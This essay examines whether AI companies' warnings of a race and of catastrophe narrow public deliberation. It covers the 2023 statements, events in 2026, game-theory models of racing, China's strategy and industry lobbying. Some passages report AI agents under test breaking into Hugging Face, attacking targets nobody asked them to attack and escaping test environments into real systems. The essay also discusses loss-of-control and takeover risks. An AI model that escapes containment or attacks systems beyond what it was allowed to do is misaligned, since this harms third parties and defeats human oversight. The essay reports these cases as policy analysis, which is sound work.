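# Do AI companies' warnings of a race and of catastrophe shut the public out of decisions about AI?

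## What do AI companies warn of, and what would shutting out the public mean?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 their leaders have warned that their technology could lead to catastrophe, including human extinction. Many people in the industry also say that competition among companies and between the United States and China makes it hard for anyone to slow down.

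Critics argue that these warnings leave the public with fewer choices about AI. Others reply that the warnings are sincere, that independent scientists share them, and that they have brought stronger measures into ordinary politics, including a proposed ban on the most powerful systems. The two sides are often arguing about different questions, one about the companies' motives and the other about the effects of their warnings.

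The gravest warnings concern existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Company researchers usually say this could happen through superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across the full range of mental work. (AI that only matches people across that range is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.) If AI systems take over AI research, each generation can help build a stronger one, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, and the systems may become too powerful for anyone to control. The companies also warn that people could misuse AI, above all to make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks.

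The race narrative is the claim that companies or countries are competing to build advanced AI first and that falling behind would be disastrous. A person can believe this without believing in the extinction risk, or the other way round.

### From the pause letter to September 2026

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree, the letter's signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI, signed the letter. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not, and none of the three companies paused.

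Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the three heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, did sign, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize. The March signers had proposed a specific act that people could support or oppose, whereas the May signers said how high a priority the risk should be and left open what anyone should do about it. That probably helps to explain how so many people with different interests could agree.

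Altman also testified before Congress that year. He recalled in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that he had expected legislators to set up a "basic framework" for advanced AI, but three years later they had not done so.

The warnings grew more specific in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped test environments and reached real computer systems (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). On 14 July (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026), Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed that the industry pay for a standards body under federal oversight to test models before release. Semafor reported that he wanted the leading laboratories to be able to coordinate a slowdown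 if the tests found major risks.

In the same month, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that every company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Pacing here means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

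On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and some of its leaders spoke openly of the arrival of AGI. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, "An Alien Mind", arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the essay alongside the post that drew far more attention two days later.

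That post came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* notes that he also called the risk from existing models "low".

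By the next day Coxon's post had more than 110 million views, and many readers were seeing such estimates for the first time. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hubinger's figure alongside older ones: Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction caused by AI, Musk's "as high as 20%", and Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly". These figures measure different things, since Hubinger's has a ten-year limit and Amodei's also covers outcomes short of extinction. All are personal judgements, and there is no record of past cases from which to calculate a rate.

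In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development since roughly the summer, and because the Hugging Face break-in showed agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much. Slowing down to study them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His plan starts with placing outside evaluators in each company, then moves to agreements among democratic countries, and then to agreements with authoritarian ones.

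Altman and Musk both responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit independent evaluators too, while Musk replied only "Dario is right". In July, Hassabis had made his own case for a possible coordinated slowdown.

On 23 September Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the UN Security Council. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. Bengio spoke first and named three threats, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists as catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Altman spoke next and largely agreed. He said that no level of catastrophic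 risk is acceptable, whether the estimate is 10% or 0.1%. He also denied that competition prevented OpenAI from slowing down, saying that it had done so on its own before and would do so again. Amodei told the Council that AI, if badly managed, could be a risk to humanity as a whole. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released new models in the days since their calls for pacing. On 22 September President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI.

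### What public deliberation requires

Whether the public has lost something depends on what it ought to have. The standard here is public deliberation, meaning open argument among citizens and their representatives over real alternatives, with a chance of affecting the decision. The idea belongs to deliberative democracy, a tradition in political theory whose best-known writers include Jürgen Habermas and Joshua Cohen. They hold, roughly, that a decision is legitimate when the people it binds could have reached it by reasoning together as equals. Publicity falls well short of this standard, because the people who see a post with 110 million views may still have no say in any decision.

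Deliberation first needs real alternatives. An alternative is real only if people with power are willing to consider it and someone could carry it out. In September 2026 Americans could hear proposals to leave the companies alone, to test models before release, to pace development, or to pause it and ban superintelligence. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were saying that one alternative, a coordinated slowdown, did not fully exist yet, because nobody had built the means to check that everyone was complying.

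People also need information about AI, and the companies hold most of it. Outsiders learn what an unreleased model did in a test mostly from its developer. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, though it was working on one.

People affected by a decision should get a hearing, including those whose worries differ from the experts'. Axios observes that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic. A family with a rising power bill has no obvious way to be heard if the only question open for discussion is how to prevent catastrophe.

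Finally, the argument must be able to change the result. The three years after Altman's first testimony show how this can fail, since they brought many hearings and headlines but no federal framework. The companies did not necessarily cause that failure. Altman himself blamed the speed of the technology and legislators' fear of slowing innovation.

The company heads accept at least part of this standard in public. Altman told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Amodei writes that pacing would give society more time for "the necessary public deliberations". But in the same sentence he says that society must have a say in how people use the technology, which is less than a say in whether anyone builds it.

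A single warning can help with one of these requirements and hurt another. Hubinger's post gave the public information it had mostly lacked, which was what a senior safety researcher believes about his own employer's product, but it could still push other people's concerns down the agenda. The public would be worse off if company leaders believed their work might kill everyone and kept quiet about it, so a critic who takes the danger seriously can hardly want silence. The complaint has to be about how the companies warn, or about the conclusions they attach to the warning.

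### Intention, benefit and effect

The claim that warnings "serve to shut out" the public may mean that executives talk of extinction or of a race in order to keep voters and legislators away from decisions the executives would rather make themselves. It may instead mean that the companies gain money, standing or influence when the public has less say, whether or not anyone planned it. Or it may mean only that the warnings have this effect, because people who hear them conclude that the matter is settled or beyond them and drop options they might have considered.

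Claims about why companies give warnings need different evidence from claims about how the warnings affect public debate and policy, and proving one does not prove the other. A company's gain from a warning does not prove its motive, though people often treat it as if it did. A company preparing to sell shares may profit from looking careful even if its chief executive never considered the sale.

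The reaction in September was mostly about motives. According to Axios, commentators widely treated Hubinger's post either as a public-relations blunder or as deliberate "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. A few days earlier, Altman had also questioned motives, telling Axios that "doomerism" in pursuit of power or control is "really bad" (he said the same of blind optimism). These claims about motive don't establish what effect the warnings had.

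A sincere warning can narrow debate. On the day of Coxon's post, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead, he added, "nothing else matters." Even if Bessent, who does not work for an AI company, believes every word, anyone who accepts his argument must rule out a pause and rank every other concern about AI below staying ahead of China.

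A cynical warning can widen debate as well as a sincere one. Even if the companies' talk of extinction had been advertising from the start, Senator Bernie Sanders could still use it to push for restrictions no advertiser would want. Huamani reports that the day after Coxon's post, Sanders pointed out that "the very people building this technology" admit that it could threaten humanity's future, and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

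### The competing explanations

Critics describe four main ways the warnings could shut the public out. The inevitability critique is that talk of a race persuades people that someone will build advanced AI whatever any company, country or public decides, a belief Karpf rejects outright. The distraction critique is that focusing on existential risk draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as deaths in war. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes this argument in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026). The expert-control critique is that presenting AI as a threat to survival moves decisions from ordinary politics to security officials and technical specialists. The capture critique is that the companies use the danger to win rules that suit them and burden smaller competitors.

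The rival explanation is that company leaders and researchers warn of catastrophe because they believe it could happen, and ask for outside restraint because they doubt that any one company can provide it alone.

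## How can talk of a race rule out other choices?

When Scott Bessent said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", he was giving the short form of a longer argument. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. AGI is possible, and somebody will build it before long.
2. A rival will keep building it whatever we do.
3. Whoever gets there first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
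4. The world would be better off if we held that advantage than if the rival did.

Anyone who accepts all four has few alternatives left. Refusing to build AGI leaves it to the rival, and delaying does the same more slowly. Building something else, such as narrower tools for medicine, does nothing about the rival's project. People can still debate who will win and how to help them win.

Restraint looks useless if a rival will build AGI anyway, but it looks dangerous only if coming second would be a disaster. Otherwise a country could let others take the risks and adopt the technology afterwards, as most countries do with most inventions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief in such a disaster the "dominance doctrine". People who hold it expect recursive self-improvement to widen even a small lead until nobody can catch up.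 They think the leader could then use its AI to design weapons that disarm everyone else cheaply. All this assumes that the winner can control its own superintelligence. The paper notes that people who expect extinction largely agree with the doctrine about how fast and how powerful AI will become, but disagree that the winner could control it.

In the argument, "we" can mean a company or a country, and the two are easy to confuse. A chief executive may be right that competitors won't stop, but a legislature can stop every company in its country at once, so it doesn't follow that the public has no choice. That conclusion requires a foreign rival, which is why China matters so much to the argument.

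### How inevitability closes a discussion

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because a goal so abstract and absolute takes priority over everything else by default. For example, the institute cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's climate costs by saying that humans aren't set up to coordinate on climate change. On this reasoning, AGI has the best chance of solving the problem, so the world needs more data centres. Anyone who objects to a data centre on climate grounds then seems to be opposing the solution to climate change.

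The institute also argues that the belief that "if one company doesn't achieve it, another will" gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that people already live with. Stories about AGI present workers as people to whom a great change will happen, although workers know a good deal about how that change might go in their own jobs. The institute says extinction warnings make AI look all-powerful, which feeds the idea that America must keep it out of Chinese hands and narrows the policy debate to speeding up or slowing down.

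Part of this case is weaker now because AI has advanced a great deal since the 2025 survey that the institute relied on. In that survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The institute's objection to claims of inevitability still holds, because people can decide whether to build something they are able to build.

The pattern is older than the AI industry. Leonardi and Jackson (2004), in *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, studied how executives justified two contested mergers, Qwest's takeover of the telephone company US West and AOL's takeover of Time Warner. They drew on nearly 250 newspaper articles from 1998 to 2002, along with speeches and press releases. They found that executives in both cases relied on technological determinism, the belief that technology follows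 its own course and society has to adapt. "We can't do anything to change it," a Qwest board member said of fibre optics.

Leonardi and Jackson argue that such stories bring about "discursive closure", the communication theorist Stanley Deetz's term for suppressing a conflict before it can take place. The executives presented people's decisions as if they were natural events. Because the outcome was supposedly inevitable, they didn't need to discuss what consumers wanted, and questions about power and control seemed irrelevant to a story about what technology does. AOL and Time Warner's leaders said that television, telephones and computers were bound to merge, but also that this required their two companies to merge. AI companies make a similar pair of claims when they say that AGI is coming regardless and that they must be the ones to build it. Both claims can be true, but together they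 leave no room to question the company's own decision.

The study covers what executives said but doesn't show whether anyone believed them. Regulators and shareholders may have had other reasons for letting both mergers go through. The talk of destiny didn't last long, as the executives who took over afterwards repeatedly condemned the internet boom's irrational exuberance.

Unlike the merging companies, which were predicting what a technology would do, people who warn of an AI race are predicting what a rival will do, and the rival can hear them and react. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) therefore considered the dangers of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small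 pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Drawing on their work, Hagendorff (2019) concluded in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* that the race makes precautions and cooperation less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". A small numerical example shows how a narrative alone could do this.

### A game with two countries

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to restrain AI development or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the country making the choice. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

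| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This country races** | 3 | 1 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. Racing while the other holds back is worth slightly less, because it brings victory but also danger. The worst outcome is being left behind while the other races.

Let p be the chance that the other country restrains. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is the better choice when 4p is greater than 1 + 2p, which means p is greater than one half. At p = 0.6, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2. At p = 0.4, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8. The technology and the country's aims are the same in both cases, and only its opinion of the other country has changed. A speech that persuades people that the rival will never hold back can therefore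 reverse the decision by itself.

If American officials announce that they are racing, Chinese officials hear this too and have reason to lower their own estimate of p and start racing. The Americans then see China racing. Each country ends up with 1 when it could have had 4, and the prediction of a race has come true partly because people made it.

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always 1 more than the 4p from restraint. Trust no longer helps, because even a country certain that the other will restrain itself does best by racing. Game theorists call this game a prisoner's dilemma and the earlier one an assurance game or stag hunt. The assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the lone racer's payoff reaches 4, which is what each country gets if both restrain themselves.

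People who disagree about racing may disagree about p, about which game the countries are playing, or both. Describing superintelligence as a decisive weapon raises the lone racer's payoff, while warning that it could kill everyone, including the winner, lowers it. When a company leader gives both warnings, listeners can't tell which game they are in unless the leader also says which danger is greater.

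Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the contest is really a problem of trust, because racing to superintelligence makes both war and loss of control more likely. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tried to work out when this is true. In their model, winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth less, and losing control of a superintelligence harms both sides by an amount C. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe.

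When C is low, the only stable outcome is a race. When C is very high, each state pauses even if the other doesn't. They call the region in between "Trust". There, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in the first game above. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas put this region between about C = 1.6 and C = 8.9. If the loser still gets 30% of what a safe winner gets, the region runs from about 0.8 to about 5.9. So a pause is easier to sustain when people fear losing control more or fear losing the race less.

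The model also has a region, "Subversion", in which the leading state prefers to pause but the trailing state sees a chance to overtake it. The result depends on treating each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once, and on the 15% figure, which Roussel and colleagues chose themselves after looking at surveys of experts. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited for now, so their result is mainly useful against the claim that racing must always be in a country's interest.

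### Is China racing?

Much then depends on what China is doing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, concluded in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that the story of a China locked in a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the story's picture of China, but he doesn't dismiss the worry behind it, since he thinks it plausible that AI will at some point allow a leader to keep its advantage indefinitely.

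American alarm dates from 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that the target was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $190 billion in today's money. Market forecasters were already expecting $155 billion for China by 2030 and $224 billion for the United States. A government that expected AGI would presumably have aimed much higher.

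Later plans look similar, according to Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, contains no mention of AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through existing industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government does commit to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the wording is cautious. The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led drive for AGI would require.

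Spending is less clear evidence of whether China wants to race. Transformer notes that Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that says it is pursuing AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small company, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited that roadmap as a reason why the United States shouldn't stop alone. Low spending could also mean that a country wants to race but can't get the chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it wouldn't make sense for them to put all their resources into scaling up.

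In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China wasn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They add that the US government, which has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, go further and argue that the contest isn't a race and isn't worth competing in.

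These sceptics are not all independent, since Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article and Rendall and colleagues cite him repeatedly. Public documents can't rule out a secret programme, but the published evidence is consistent with several Chinese companies wanting AGI while the state mostly wants useful AI throughout the economy. People who say that Beijing is racing to superintelligence have offered little evidence about the Chinese government itself.

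U.S. officials have not always agreed on what winning the AI race means. Under President Biden, key officials came to fear that China would reach AGI first, and the government restricted exports of advanced chips. Under President Trump, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Officials in both administrations spoke of a race but chose nearly opposite policies, so race talk leaves room to argue about how to compete. Whether to compete gets much less attention, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) links the arms-race framing to a willingness to give up regulation at home.

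### Amodei's reply

Doubts about Beijing's present plans don't fully answer Dario Amodei's argument that authoritarian governments may get powerful AI first if democracies hold back. He has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily". In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" he proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Under this plan, authoritarian countries could share in the economic benefits if they became democracies, or face a superior military if they did not. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that Altman also holds that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first.

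This reply is still somewhat persuasive even if China isn't racing. A government that is in no hurry today could change its mind once it sees what AI can do, and by then the democracies would have given up their lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, adds that a lead is useful for safety, because a country that is well ahead can give up some of its lead to slow down at the critical moment.

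Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home as well as one abroad. Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that China would neither attack while it still could nor refuse the terms it was offered. And if the race narrative takes hold, a China that isn't racing may feel that it has to start. In terms of the game, the entente assumes that p is low, and acting on that assumption is likely to make p lower. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that supporters of racing then have to defend the claim that racing is America's best bet "even if it triggers an adversarial counter-reaction".

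There is little direct evidence that talk of a race changes Chinese behaviour. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, but that is only one person's view. The effect inside the United States is easier to see. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026 and called for international cooperation, conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. If politicians are criticised for talking to the other side, it becomes harder to find out whether that side would restrain itself.

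### If the race is real

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is wrong and the Chinese government is determined to build superintelligence first, a company head who says that stopping alone would achieve little is telling the truth, and critics can't fairly call that statement a trick.

But the constraint applies to whoever acts alone. Even in the version of the game where racing wins at every p, both countries would rather have 4 each than 1 each. They need a way to change the payoffs, and monitoring could do that. Suppose each country has an even chance of catching the other racing early enough to join in, in which case both end up with 1. A country that tries to race alone can then expect 3, halfway between 5 and 1, and a country that holds back while the other races can expect 0.5 instead of 0. Restraint is worth 4p + 0.5(1 − p) and racing 3p + (1 − p), so restraint is the better choice once p is greater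 than one third. If the chance of detection is a quarter or less, racing is still the better choice however much the countries trust each other. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were asking for tools of this kind.

Nobody knows yet whether such monitoring would work. Katzke and Futerman suggest that cooperation including China could establish safety standards, verification systems and controls on computing power. Rendall and colleagues question whether states would accept inspections, and expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They have more hope for joint safety research, which could help even if limits on development fail, because the first country to build a superintelligence would be more likely to know how to align it. They also warn that racing encourages secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate in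 public. A real race would therefore harm public deliberation even if nobody exaggerated it.

The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. In May 2026 they were considering official discussions on AI, with Bessent leading for the American side. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", though Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put that agreement into a written statement after the talks.

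## Has the race argument been used to block regulation?

In the United States, companies and their allies have often brought up China when lawmakers were considering rules for the technology industry. The AI Now Institute argues that since the mid-2010s the idea of an AI arms race has mainly served people with industry motives who wanted to resist regulation. Yujia He and Richard Heeks reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war" and put more emphasis on the role of governments. In their account, officials and policy commentators are the ones driving the idea, because they see AI as central to national security, while critics add that it also helps technology firms and defence contractors.

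### From Facebook's hearing to the AI Action Plan

Mark Zuckerberg made an early version of the race argument in April 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. If the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", as Transformer reports. In case a senator suggested breaking up Facebook, his notes for the hearing said that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies. The hearing was about privacy, and the argument did not depend on a belief in AGI.

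The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body that Eric Schmidt chaired, used the race to argue for more government involvement. In their 2021 report the commissioners warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". They asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. Many of the commissioners came from the industry, which stood to gain from the spending, but the export controls they asked for are a form of regulation.

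The clearest case of the race argument being used against a safety rule came in 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047. Transformer describes the bill as the first American proposal to make companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security.

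In March 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its comments on a planned AI Action Plan. It mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including those on data centres, government purchases of AI and copyright in training data. OpenAI argued that state AI laws could hurt the economy and undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The White House published the plan in July, and it included measures to remove regulatory barriers and discourage state AI rules.

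The companies got much of what they asked for, but that is weak evidence that they persuaded anyone. President Trump had already ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", so anyone hoping to influence the plan had good reason to use the same language.

Also in 2025, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would give China a chance to surge ahead. By May 2026 Kelly was also claiming that Chinese propaganda aimed to turn Americans against data centres, and that politicians who called for more regulation were "walking right into it". This goes further than arguing that a rule is too costly, because it encourages people to see a neighbour who objects to a data centre as the victim of a foreign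 campaign, which makes it easier to ignore the neighbour's concerns about electricity bills.

Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, which competes with several of the companies discussed here. But the speeches and submissions are public, and Transformer includes Anthropic among the companies that have promoted the race.

### Two arguments, mostly from different people

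The people who cite the race to oppose rules are mostly not the people who warn of extinction, though critics often describe the two arguments as parts of one campaign. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2023 that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In the same essay he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, complained that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Zuckerberg, who did not sign the 2023 extinction statement, was still calling in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note.

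This division makes sense because a product that might kill everyone is an obvious candidate for regulation. Extinction warnings therefore weaken the case for fewer rules, which is easier to make if the main danger is a foreign country.

OpenAI is the main exception. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the statement on AI extinction risk in 2023, and two years later the company cited China as a reason to be wary of state laws.

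Anthropic also warns of both a race and a catastrophe, and its position on chip exports depends on both warnings. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China because he thinks powerful AI is dangerous and that whoever builds it first will gain a great deal. In July 2023 he told the Senate that AI could pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. He also said that if the United States paused, it would hand power "to adversaries who do not share our values". At that time he was using the race to argue for chip export controls and against a pause. By September 2026 he had dropped his objection to slowing down.

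Nvidia, which makes the chips, also argues from the race but reaches the opposite conclusion. It calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each company's idea of how to win suits its business, since Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic wants its Chinese competitors to have fewer. That doesn't make either idea wrong, but knowing that someone believes in a race doesn't help much in predicting which rules they will support.

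### The super PACs and the midterms

The dispute moved into elections in August 2025 with the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs are American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network promised to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

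Leading the Future began with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later to support stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

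The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and who ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge's total for the race is a little lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the spending against Bores did not keep a supporter of AI safety out of that seat. The defeat may still have helped Leading the Future if its aim was to frighten other legislators away from writing AI laws.

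The industry grew cautious after the primaries. Sledge analyzed federal records in late October and found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's affiliates did spend $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

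AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The $250 million figure often given in news stories includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

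These results don't show whether voters accepted the race argument. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises anger over data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. According to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost in the closest races, even though the two networks wanted opposite things from Congress.

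### How far federal override has got

Opponents of state AI laws have spent two years trying to get the federal government to override them, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, who held a hearing that month called "Winning the AI Race", said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

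Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he wrote that the country was in a race with adversaries and that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win it. He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

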